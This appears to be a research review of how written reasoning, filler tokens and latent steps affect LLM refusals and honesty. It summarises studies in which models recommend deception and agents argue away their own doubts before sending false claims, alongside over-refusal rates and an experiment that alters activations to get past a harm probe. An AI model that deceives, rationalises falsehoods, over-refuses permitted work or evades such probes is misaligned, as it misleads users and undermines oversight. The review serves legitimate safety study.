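The latent tokens evidently contributed little there. The contrast with written reasoning is harder to interpret, because reasoning about the wrong question can mislead a model that didn't need written reasoning to answer. Models of this size can also answer most of the test questions from memory, which leaves little for a latent step to do. The result therefore does not contradict the transplant test on much larger models, but it does show that a model may not use its capacity for hidden computation, even when a developer has deliberately trained that capacity in.

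### What this shows about safety

There appears to be no published experiment that replaces reasoning with filler and then counts refusals, honest answers or harmful agent actions. Filler has improved arithmetic and recall, so it could also affect safety. For example, dots might help a payments agent connect a new account with an empty approval field, a small two-step problem, as they helped Kimi K2 add two facts. They might also help a model work out how to do something harmful.

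A few experiments come near the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* includes one in which the model was told to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. This resembles a refusal rule because the model must notice a property of the request and withhold an answer. Opus 4.5 replied "N/A" to 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the remaining problems did not fall. Filler produced no significant gain on two harder rules. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd-number rule but became much worse at multiplication. However, the rule still involves arithmetic, where filler was already known to help, and recognising a dangerous request may be a very different task.

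Zhang and colleagues did use harmful requests. They altered activations so that a probe would no longer classify the request as malicious, then checked whether the model complied. In LLaMA 3 8B, this worked 50% of the time when they altered the written reasoning and 5% when they altered the latent tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 12% and 10%. The latent tokens had little influence on the decision in most of these models, but there were only five of them, and a written trace has many more positions to alter. The experiment also doesn't show whether adding latent tokens makes a model refuse more often.

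Ri and colleagues prevented reasoning models from ending their traces, forcing them to continue past the point where they would have answered. Neither the ASR nor the ORR changed much, which is weak evidence against a benefit from computation alone. But the extra text was ordinary reasoning, and it came after a full trace, when any benefit from additional passes may already have run out. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to reason often changed its answer from deceptive to honest before it had written any reasoning, so extra passes over a trace cannot explain that change.

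Anyone who runs the missing experiment will have to account for cues. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports on a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. The model gave harmful answers to unsafe requests 42.4% of the time when its response opened with "Okay", but only 0.2% of the time when a paragraph break came before the same word. The two openings differ by hardly any computation. A row of dots could reduce harmful answers in the same way, because the dots happen to resemble the start of a kind of text in which refusals are common.

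Varying the number of dots would help tell the explanations apart, since a cue should work after a few tokens, while a benefit from computation should grow with more of them. Moving the dots in front of the request would also help. The most direct test would be a transplant that copies the activations at the dots from a harmful request into a harmless one, to see whether the model starts to refuse.

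## Why models become more honest after reasoning

Yuan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that language models recommend honest choices more often when they reason first. They argued that the content of the reasoning cannot fully explain the change, which is the most direct claim that reasoning can improve a model's behaviour regardless of what the reasoning says. They proposed that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so a model that keeps writing tends to move towards an honest answer.

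### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

DoubleBind is a set of dilemmas written for the study, each with an honest option, a deceptive option and a cost for choosing honesty. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can credit the teammate and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000, or accept the praise and say nothing. The study also used honesty dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, and added costs to them. In one of these, a competitive gamer can report a bug and lose the match, or exploit it and win the prize money. Models tended to become less honest as the cost rose.

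The two options were labelled A and B in random order. For an immediate answer, the researchers read off the model's probabilities for the two letters straight after the dilemma. For a reasoned answer, they first had the model write 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or set no length. They tested six open models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. All six were ordinary chat versions with no special training in writing reasoning traces. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial reasoning model, at its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

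Without reasoning, the honest option was already the more probable one about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honesty more likely across the model families, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. The study plots these gains by model and reasoning length but gives no overall figure. Because most answers were already honest, at most about a fifth could switch from deceptive to honest, and some switched the other way.

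Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but how much reasoning it was set to do made almost no difference. Perhaps only the early reasoning helps. Or the model may have written about as much reasoning at every setting, which is why Kraishan recommends that such studies report the number of reasoning tokens actually used.

Some of the gain came from reducing an order bias. When models answered immediately, they favoured whichever option came last, so they were more likely to recommend deception when the deceptive option was last. Reasoning weakened this bias and increased honesty most in those cases. It still increased honesty in nearly all conditions when the honest option came last, so the order effect cannot be the whole explanation.

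Often the request to reason was enough to switch the model's answer to the honest one before it had written any reasoning. The test for this used dilemmas where the answer changed with reasoning, and forced the model to answer before its first sentence of reasoning and again after each one.

All of this evidence concerns the advice models give. Yuan and colleagues chose to measure recommendations because they are easier to control, and they acknowledge that this does not capture "what the model would actually do under stress". People also labeled the options "honest" or "deceptive", and some of the labels are debatable. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to a child whose parents are strict vegetarians. The option labeled honest is to admit that the child ate it, but the model's reasoning includes the objection that this shifts the blame to the child.

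### Drifting out of deception

In the geometric account, a model's activations at any moment are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. From some points the model would recommend honesty, and from others deception. Every new token moves the point. The researchers propose that the honest region is large and well connected, while the deceptive regions are small and scattered. They call deception metastable, a physics term for a state that lasts only until something disturbs it, like a ball resting in a shallow dip on a hillside.

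Suppose that each sentence of reasoning turns a deceptive leaning into an honest one with probability a, and an honest leaning into a deceptive one with probability b. If a share h₀ of the leanings is honest at the start, the share after n sentences is

hₙ = h\* + (h₀ − h\*)(1 − a − b)ⁿ, where h\* = a / (a + b)

With invented values of a = 0.30 and b = 0.05, and 80% honest at the start, the honest share is 82% after one sentence, 85% after four and 86% after sixteen. It rises with the length of the reasoning and then levels off, although the calculation doesn't use the content of any sentence.

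But the same calculation would hold if a were larger than b because arguments for honesty are more convincing than arguments for deception. The content of the reasoning would then fully explain the increase in honesty. A geometric explanation needs evidence that deceptive answers are fragile for some reason other than the arguments in the trace.

Yuan and colleagues disturbed the models in three ways. They reworded the dilemmas, changing word choice, punctuation and the order of the options. They randomly sampled five reasoning traces for each dilemma. They also added random noise to one layer's activations at every generation step, scaled to 2% of the magnitude of the last token's embedding. Each time, deceptive answers flipped to honest much more often than the reverse.

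For repeated sampling, this difference follows from honesty being the more common answer. Suppose a model gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive answers to 100 dilemmas, and then answers them all again. Nothing distinguishes the first run from the second, so on average as many answers will change from deceptive to honest as the other way round. If ten change in each direction, half of the deceptive answers have flipped but only an eighth of the honest ones. In general, if h is the share of honest answers, and f_D and f_H are the flip rates of deceptive and honest answers, then

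f_D / f_H = h / (1 − h)

If a model answers honestly 80% of the time, drawing another sample is four times as likely to flip a given deceptive answer as a given honest one, whatever the shape of the model's internal space. Honest answers are also four times as common, so the flips in the two directions cancel out, and resampling does not by itself make the model more honest. The same reasoning applies to the reworded dilemmas if the original wording was typical of the alternatives.

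The noise test avoids some of this difficulty, but when the models had to answer immediately, noise had no significant effect except in Gemma 3 12B on DailyDilemmas. The researchers suggest this is because noise is added only once to an immediate answer but accumulates over a long reasoning trace. But noise during reasoning also changes the words the model writes, and that may be why the answer changes.

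### Honest stretches and broken paths

In a fourth test, the researchers followed single traces, again forcing an answer after each sentence and counting how many sentences in a row led to the same recommendation. They used only cases where reasoning had changed the answer, with equal numbers changing in each direction, so the results could not favor honesty simply because it was more common. Honest stretches were longer than deceptive ones and first appeared sooner. They also tended to lengthen as the trace went on. The average rank correlation between a stretch's length and its place in the sequence was 0.77 for honest stretches and 0.57 for deceptive ones.

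This is better evidence for an asymmetry, but the researchers' own control weakens it. When a model eventually abandoned an answer, it had held that answer only in short stretches, with no significant difference in length between honest and deceptive answers. The researchers still think deception is fragile in its own right. Longer honest stretches could also reflect better arguments for honesty.

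The most geometric test examined the path between two states that lead to the same recommendation. The researchers took the last-layer activations just before the answer letter from two traces that ended with the same letter and the same kind of recommendation. They blended one set of activations into the other in small steps and recorded the probability of that letter at each step. A path "survived" if the probability never fell below 0.5. If the deceptive regions are small and separated, paths between them should sometimes fail to survive.

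| Model | Honest paths that survived | Deceptive paths that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 192 of 192 | 161 of 192 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 294 of 294 | 146 of 294 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 315 of 315 | 315 of 315 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 192 of 192 | 192 of 192 |

In Gemma 3 12B, 16% of the deceptive paths failed and none of the honest ones did. In Olmo, half of the deceptive paths failed. The two 4-billion-parameter models had no gaps. With added noise, 172 honest and 164 deceptive paths survived in Qwen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Gemma 3 4B, 82% of honest paths survived the heaviest noise, compared with 73% of deceptive ones.

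The cosine similarity between states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, follows the same pattern. In Gemma 3 12B it averaged 0.94 for honest pairs and 0.88 for deceptive pairs, and Olmo's averages were further apart. In the two small models, the averages were almost equal. Yuan and colleagues saw the gain in honesty across model families, so scattered deceptive regions can hardly be the general explanation.

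A path can fail without moving towards honesty. A transformer's final step computes a score for each token that is essentially a weighted sum of the last-layer activations. If two states both score A above B, any blend of the two does as well. So if the researchers blended the activations that feed directly into this step, the other letter could not have overtaken the chosen one, and the lost probability must have gone to tokens other than A and B. The gaps may then show only that deceptive states differ more from each other than honest ones do, not that the model slips out of deceptive states into honesty.

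### Whether the text matters after all

The researchers' main argument against content as the explanation is that a reader often cannot tell from the reasoning what the model will recommend. They took traces from Gemma 3 27B, half ending in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones, and cut each trace just before it revealed the decision. This left about 1,000 words on average. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the decisions, using three slightly different prompts. It correctly predicted 97% of the honest decisions and 53% of the deceptive ones, and the researchers describe the second figure as no better than chance.

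That would be fair if the rater had also called about half of the honest traces deceptive. But the wording in the study's main text and appendix suggests that the two figures are separate success rates, one for traces that ended in deception and one for traces that ended honestly. On that reading, the rater called 53% of deceptive traces deceptive and only 3% of honest ones, so a deceptive trace was about 18 times as likely to get that verdict. In a balanced sample, about 95% of the "deceptive" verdicts would be right, as would 75% of all verdicts. The rater usually assumed a trace was honest unless something in the text suggested otherwise.

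The appendix repeats the test with other models, using the first 1,000 words of each trace. The rater correctly judged 99% of honest and 81% of deceptive traces from Qwen 3 30B, and 93% and 73% from Olmo 3 7B. Some of these excerpts included the decision, so the figures are probably too high. In another comparison that supports the same conclusion, the researchers gave Gemini pairs of traces, one honest and one deceptive, and asked which moved more steadily from its opening to its conclusion. It chose the honest one 68% of the time on average.

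So the text does carry information about the decision, but it may not have caused it, because a feature of the dilemma could tilt both the reasoning and the recommendation towards deception. A low success rate at predicting the decision from the text would not have ruled out a causal role either. For example, the babysitter trace sets out the advantages and disadvantages of both options at length, arrives at a conflict between "ethical responsibility and financial necessity", and then recommends the lie. A reader who stops before the recommendation has little to go on, but the model reads the whole text, including the recommendation, before giving the letter.

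The repeated samples give better evidence that what a model writes affects its recommendation. When a model answers the same dilemma twice without added noise, the prompt and the network are identical, and only the words it writes differ. Yuan and colleagues also note that in the traces they gave to the rater, the model put more than 90% of its probability on the option it recommended. Chance played little part in the final choice of letter, at least in those cases, so if another trace for the same dilemma led to a different recommendation, something in the words must have caused the change. That could have been an argument or a phrase with no bearing on honesty. Swapping traces between runs on the same dilemma, or rewording a trace while keeping its arguments, would help distinguish these possibilities.

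The researchers also measured whether reasoning helped different models on the same dilemmas. For each pair of models, they divided the number of dilemmas where reasoning turned both towards honesty by the number where it turned at least one. The average was 0.17. They conclude that the benefit depends more on each model's quirks than on the dilemma. But different models also write different reasoning, so the low overlap is also compatible with the benefit coming from what the reasoning says.

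The experiment had no condition in which filler or neutral text replaced the reasoning, so it cannot show how much of the gain in honesty came from the process of reasoning and how much from its content. Extra computation may have contributed, since Brauer and colleagues found that filler alone can improve answers to factual questions. The clearest evidence for something other than content is the change that happened before any reasoning. The drift through internal space cannot explain that change either, because the model had not yet written anything.

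### People under time pressure

Yuan and colleagues say that people, unlike their models, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. They rely on two experiments. In the first, from *Does the truth come naturally?*, Capraro (2017) asked 1,013 participants to report a piece of private information either within 5 seconds or after at least 30. Participants could earn more by lying, and those who had to answer quickly were more honest than those who had to wait.

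*Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2018) set out to fix two flaws in the design. Each participant belonged to Group 1 or Group 2 and had to report which. In the first experiment, the truth earned the participant and a partner 10 cents each, while a lie earned the participant 20 cents and the partner 9. Lying therefore raised the combined payoff, and someone could have lied for that reason. Participants also always saw their own group number, so people in a hurry might have just typed what they saw.

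In the new version, a lie paid the participant 15 cents and the partner 5, which kept the total the same. Half of the participants saw their partner's number instead of their own, so they had to type a different number to be honest. If hurried people just copied what they saw, time pressure would make this half less honest. Of 2,033 recruits, 1,389 passed a test on the payoffs and took part.

| Number on the screen | Honest under time pressure | Honest after a delay | p-value |
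|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | 65.5% | 56.8% | 0.017 |
| Partner's | 72.5% | 69.7% | 0.415 |

Time pressure did not reduce honesty in the second group, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Honesty rose slightly there, but the increase could be chance. The difference between the two groups' increases could also be chance (p = 0.241), so the experiment does not show whether time pressure has the same effect in both versions. The time pressure was also fairly mild. Only 8.4% of the hurried participants answered within 5 seconds, and they took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 41.4 seconds for those who had to wait.

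Other experiments have had mixed results. Capraro and colleagues explain that two studies from 2012 found that honesty requires deliberation, one later study supported Capraro's finding, and another found no effect. The meta-analysis *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* combined 73 results from 12,711 people. When the victim of a lie was abstract, encouraging people to rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by a little under half (log odds ratio 0.38). When the victim was a specific person, it had no significant effect. Capraro's game has a specific victim, the partner, so the pooled evidence does not support the idea that quick answers are more honest, even in games like this one.

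*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024) reviews truth-telling alongside cooperation, altruism and other social behaviour, and concludes that intuition favours habits connected with self-preservation, such as avoiding harm to oneself and to others. On this view, a quick answer might be honest when a lie would hurt somebody and dishonest when it would not. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis, found substantial publication bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour.

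Psychologists disagree about whether honesty takes effort (the "will" hypothesis) or comes naturally (the "grace" hypothesis). *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes the conflict as unresolved and suggests that each hypothesis may be true of different people. Most people are honest by default and a minority are dishonest by default, and pressure strengthens whichever tendency they have. Brain-imaging studies fit this idea, since honest participants used cognitive control when they cheated and dishonest ones used it when they told the truth.

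The contrast between people and models is less simple than it appears. Yuan and colleagues describe honesty as a default that their models reach through deliberation, whereas Shalvi and colleagues expect people to fall back on their default when they cannot deliberate. The experiments also measured different things. Participants who lied kept the extra money, while the models gave advice on imaginary dilemmas and had nothing at stake. A model that answers immediately does no written reasoning first, while a hurried person still has several seconds to think.

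### When reasoning goes with deception

In games where deceiving an opponent helps a player win, reasoning appears to have the opposite effect. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason. The reasoning versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and of Mistral Small misrepresented their actions considerably more often, mostly where deception made strategic sense. But the reasoning versions had also received more training, which could account for the difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing a reasoning trace.

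*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found something similar for cooperation. In economic games, models with reasoning cooperated less and were less willing to punish those who broke the group's norms. In repeated play, groups that included them earned less in total. The study of people that inspired the paper's title found the same pattern. Cooperation is not honesty, but in both kinds of game a model can work out by reasoning what the selfish choice pays. Honesty also costs money in the DoubleBind dilemmas, but the money belongs to someone else and the model is only giving advice.

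Deceptive answers can also come with longer reasoning, which seems at odds with the finding that longer reasoning makes models more honest. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 210 multiple-choice questions, with instructions to answer as a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter", someone who answers without caring what is true. The researchers expected lying to take the most reasoning, since a liar has to find the truth and then avoid it, and indifference to take the least.

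| Model | Reasoning when truthful, compared with lying | Reasoning when truthful, compared with indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10% fewer tokens | 9% fewer tokens |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% fewer tokens | 52% fewer tokens |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68% fewer tokens | 75% fewer tokens |

Truthful answers took the least reasoning. The table excludes answers with no reasoning, which made up 28% of Gemma's truthful answers but only 6% of its lies. Indifference, however, took about as much reasoning as lying, and more in Qwen, which counts against the idea that suppressing the truth takes the extra tokens. But the models did not behave as if they were really indifferent. Choosing at random would have given 25% correct answers, while GPT-OSS gave 76% and Gemma 12%.

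Morales and colleagues quote traces that suggest other explanations. Some models used tokens to work out what their role required, and Qwen sometimes considered whether the instruction was a test of its safety rules. The researchers also say that a model trained to be honest may need extra reasoning to act against that training, which would fit the idea that honesty is a stable default. An instruction to choose the option after the correct one would be a useful control, because a model would still have to find the right answer and avoid it but would not have to pretend to be a liar.

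These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. Morales and colleagues fixed whether the model should lie and measured how much it wrote. Yuan's team instead measured how often the model recommended deception when the amount it should write was fixed. Writing more could make a model more honest even if its lies come with longer traces than its honest answers. The length of a logged trace is therefore weak evidence of whether deliberation helped.

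The content of reasoning can also help a model justify a lie. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents sent messages on behalf of an employee whose goals sometimes conflicted with telling the truth. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false. Of these, 18 argued the doubt away before sending the claim, and 12 of those 18 ended up treating it as true. One agent recognised that its statement was false, then concluded that "it's not a lie". Telling agents never to lie on the employee's behalf did not solve the problem.

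These agents were taking actions rather than giving advice, so they resemble the payments agent more closely than anything in DoubleBind does. But the count covers only agents that sent the false claim, not any that dropped it after thinking it over, so it cannot show whether reasoning made false messages more or less common. An agent that wrote no reasoning might have sent the same message without leaving a record of doubt.

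## When a reasoning model decides to refuse

Yuan and colleagues found that models recommend honest choices more often when they reason first. For harmful requests, however, Ri and colleagues at Princeton found that a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning usually predicts whether it will refuse, and that the rest of the reasoning seldom changes the outcome.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

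The researchers tested four open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. Of their 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 disguised a harmful request to get it past safety training and 500 concerned threats to national security and public safety. Their 2,885 harmless prompts came from collections that tend to provoke over-refusal. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers judged it to be one.

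For the probe, they enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts and ran each model once per prompt. They trained a simple classifier on the last-layer activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would refuse, and tested it only on held-out prompts. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

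The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models, and from 0.90 to 0.97 with harmful and harmless prompts pooled. A second classifier that received only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, so the signal is in the activations rather than the token's text.

| Model | ASR | ORR | AUROC from activations (pooled) | AUROC from first token's text (pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
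| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.94 | 0.60 |

### A decision or a reaction to the prompt

The probe does not establish that the model decides whether to refuse before it starts to reason. Olmo's text classifier scored exactly 0.500 with no variation, as it would if every trace opened with the same word. In that case, the activations at that word depend only on the prompt, so the probe must make the same prediction for every run of a prompt, even if the model refuses on some runs and complies on others. It can only identify prompts that the model tends to refuse. Similarly, someone might predict from the wording of a mathematics problem whether a model will solve it, although the model still needs to reason to solve it.

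The early signal may only measure how harmful the prompt looks. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a small experiment that separates perceived harm from refusal, using a method that expresses a medical model's internal states in words. While the model was still reading, concern about safety appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. A stance of refusal appeared that early for only 5 of the 14, but for all 14 once the model was writing its answer. In six other cases the same concerns appeared, but the model complied.

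Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-4B. Their probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones whether or not the model reasoned. The probes also distinguished refusals from compliance when the model answered directly, but refusals and compliance overlapped while the model was writing a reasoning trace.

Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions in the prompt. Prediction was poor for most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. An early decision would produce this pattern, but so would a signal of harmfulness, because a disguised request may not look harmful until its last line.

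They also measured how far apart refusing and complying traces were at each point in the reasoning, using the ratio

J = (squared distance between the two groups' average activations) / (total variance within the groups)

In these four models and five others, J was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. In the middle of a trace, the activations also reflect whichever word the model is writing. The words differ from trace to trace, which increases the variance within each group and lowers J regardless of what has happened to the decision. So although the fall could suggest that the decision is already settled and hidden during the reasoning, it could also come from this added variance.

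All of these measurements were taken without changing the activations, so they can't show whether the early signal helps cause the model's decision. Transplanting the first-token activations, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots, would test this.

### What the first fifth of a trace settles

To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each, and drew eight final answers from every shortened trace. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, then

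continuation variance = the average of 4q(1 − q) over the shortened traces

Seven refusals in eight answers give 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. Eight refusals give 0, and an even split gives 1. If each answer were equally likely to be a refusal or not, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight answers often split unevenly.

All four models scored below 0.2 when the researchers kept only a fifth of the trace, and the scores fell further as they kept more. The researchers conclude that the rest of a trace mostly follows the direction set by its opening and rarely changes it.

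A score of 0.2 can arise in different ways. Every shortened trace might have a 6% chance of leading to the opposite of its usual answer. Or nearly a quarter of the traces might be equally likely to lead to either answer, while each of the rest always leads to the same one. If the evenly split traces come from the ambiguous prompts, later reasoning could matter a lot in exactly the cases where a company would want it to.

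The measure also reveals little about the effect of the first fifth itself. Suppose that four of the eight traces for a prompt open by stating that a story about a chemist is really a request for a recipe, and their continuations always end in refusal. The other four open by planning the story, and their continuations always end in compliance. The continuation variance is 0, even though whether the model refuses depends entirely on the opening sentences. In a 1,000-token trace, the first fifth is 200 tokens long, which is enough for an argument. Comparing refusal rates between traces for the same prompt would show how much the outcome depends on what the model happens to write there.

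The answers may also have come too soon to show what further reasoning would do. The study describes drawing "final responses" from each shortened trace, which suggests that the model had to answer at the cut instead of continuing to reason. If so, a low score means that eight immediate answers agreed with one another. A model that refused every time after a fifth of its trace and complied every time after all of it would score 0 at both points. As the researchers let the traces grow towards their natural length, three models did tend to comply with more requests, harmful and harmless alike, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more.

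### Changes of stance in the text

Some traces appear to deliberate, for example by planning an answer and then raising a safety concern. Ri and colleagues looked for such changes of stance in four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful. Three commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Wherever the stance changed, the researchers cut the trace once before the change and once after it, drew 100 answers from each version, and compared the refusal rates. If a turn towards refusal raised the number of refusals from 40 to 70, they recorded a shift of +0.30, and if it lowered the number, they recorded a negative shift.

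Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces contained at least one change of stance. Of these changes, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters came when at least 95 of the 100 answers already agreed. This leaves 9 to 19 changes per hundred traces that measurably affected the answer.

The few changes of stance that had a significant effect are the best evidence in the study that what the reasoning says affects the answer. They pushed the answer in the direction of their wording 87% to 98% of the time. Extra computation cannot account for this, because it would not favour refusal after a worried sentence and compliance after a willing one.

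The reported share of stance changes with no effect is probably too high. In a check of 436 traces, all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. Each sentence got the majority label, but some errors will have survived, and one mislabelled sentence in an otherwise steady trace creates two changes of stance that never happened. With 100 answers on each side of a change, the test would also usually miss a real shift from 50% to 60%.

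The test also cannot show how often the text of a trace matters overall. Even if a steady argument for refusal produced the refusal, the trace contains no change of stance for the researchers to measure. And where the answers already agreed before a change, earlier sentences may have caused that agreement.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found a similar shortage of real deliberation in four reasoning models. On most prompts the reasoning stayed safe throughout, like a "rubber-stamp", and when it turned harmful it seldom recovered. The paper argues that both patterns contribute to over-refusal. A model may have to consider how it could answer an ambiguous request, notice a problem and turn back in order to judge the request well, but current reasoning traces rarely show this process.

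### Switching the reasoning off

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning measures only the total effect of reasoning, but it still helps test the claim that the outcome is settled beforehand. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, then compared the majority verdicts. The verdict stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. When reasoning changed the verdict, it mostly moved Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 toward compliance and GPT-OSS toward refusal. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

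A majority verdict can stay the same even when the refusal rate changes, as when refusals fall from 30 in 32 to 18. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis counting every shift in the refusal rate and reached much the same conclusion, with Phi-4 a mild exception. For some models, the verdict still changed on up to 30% of prompts, which is more than one would expect if deliberation added nothing. However, most of these changes moved the models along the trade-off between ASR and ORR instead of improving their judgement.

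#### No reasoning, one sentence, or much more

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, found much larger differences in smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They compared the models' usual reasoning with an empty reasoning block, a fixed sentence about being able to answer "without thinking much", and longer reasoning. To lengthen the reasoning, they replaced the marker that ends it, sometimes adding the word "Wait", until the model had produced the marker ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses to 310 openly harmful requests and 250 disguised ones.

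| Reasoning | R1-7B, open | R1-7B, disguised | R1-70B, open | R1-70B, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trace | 36.4% | 49.6% | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| None | 99.7% | 89.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| One fixed sentence | 94.2% | 64.0% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Prolonged trace | 42.2% | 52.0% | 86.9% | 73.2% |

Responses were least safe with the usual trace in every column, and both shortening and prolonging the trace made them safer. The amount of computation alone cannot explain that pattern. The fixed sentence is a control for content, though only a rough one because it is much shorter than the traces it replaced. If anything, the sentence encourages the model to answer, yet it led to far safer responses than the models' own reasoning. Something in that reasoning seems to have made them more likely to comply.

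Part of the advantage of not reasoning comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues count the trace as part of the response, so a refusal after a harmful trace could still count as unsafe. When they judged the two parts separately, 22.4% of responses to the open requests combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. But 36.5% of the answers were unsafe, compared with less than 5% of responses from any of the distilled models with an empty block, so the scoring doesn't explain most of the difference. Neither set contained harmless requests, so the results can't establish whether the difference reflects better judgement.

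On the open requests, the answer was unsafe in 61% of cases when the trace was unsafe and in 4% when the trace was safe. The request itself could explain some of this difference, since a well-disguised request may lead to both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer.

#### Disagreement about Qwen3

Users can switch reasoning on and off in the Qwen3 models, which should allow a clean comparison, but two groups got opposite results. Yan and colleagues found more harmful responses with reasoning on at all four model sizes they tested.

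| Model | Harmful responses without reasoning | Harmful responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% |

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, tested models on 1,128 harmful requests, balanced between low, medium and high risk. Reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) more dangerous, but it made the medium-sized ones safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful detail. The researchers attribute the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency to treat malicious requests as legitimate hypotheticals. They inferred this from the model's reasoning traces and did not test it by changing them.

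The two studies used different requests and scoring rules. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each response from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful, while Gao and colleagues scored risk and practical usefulness separately. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but nobody appears to have run both tests on the same outputs. The Princeton result for Qwen3-8B agrees with the finding that reasoning increases compliance.

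Gao and colleagues also compared 19 reasoning models and found that those with more harmful content in their traces gave riskier answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. But a model with weak safety training will tend to write both worse traces and worse answers, so this correlation across models does not show that cleaning up a model's trace would make its answers safer.

#### An empty reasoning block is not neutral

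Switching off reasoning in these models usually means leaving an empty space between the markers where a trace would go. Yan and colleagues found that this space can itself encourage refusal. In Qwen3-4B, they identified attention heads, the units that carry out attention, that focused on the empty space when the model received a harmful request. Disabling these heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than disabling randomly chosen heads did.

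This format effect complicates every comparison with reasoning switched off. A model may refuse more without a trace because it has learned to associate an empty reasoning block with short, cautious answers, not because reasoning itself makes refusal less likely. None of the comparisons above includes a length-matched control, which would separate these explanations.

#### Better results from Claude

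Anthropic's own tests of its Claude models are more favourable to reasoning. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report from February 2026, gives results for four models in their default mode and with "extended thinking", in which they reason for longer. The standard tests used about 6,000 handwritten prompts in seven languages. In a harder set of 140,000 generated prompts, harmful requests were less explicit and harmless ones came with elaborate justifications. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the default mode and the second is for extended thinking.

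| Model | Unsafe replies, standard | Harmless requests refused, standard | Unsafe replies, harder | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.47%, 0.26% | 0.80%, 0.56% | 0.89%, 0.75% | 0.06%, 0.02% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.43%, 0.18% | 0.74%, 0.93% | 0.87%, 0.58% | 0.95%, 0.71% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63%, 1.47% | 0.10%, 0.07% | 1.56%, 1.65% | 11.69%, 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.55%, 1.05% | 0.33%, 0.20% | 0.95%, 1.81% | 7.15%, 4.87% |

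Unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests both became less common in five of the eight comparisons, although some of the differences are within the margins of error. Reasoning seems to have improved these models' judgement a little, an improvement Ri and colleagues did not see in any of their models. Sonnet 4.5 improved most on the harder harmless requests, where extended thinking cut refusals by more than half with hardly any change in unsafe replies. Anthropic says that this model tends to treat a detailed justification as a possible attempt to look legitimate, and perhaps longer reasoning helps it return to the actual question. Haiku 4.5 behaved more like the Princeton models on the harder prompts, refusing fewer harmless requests but giving almost twice as many unsafe replies.

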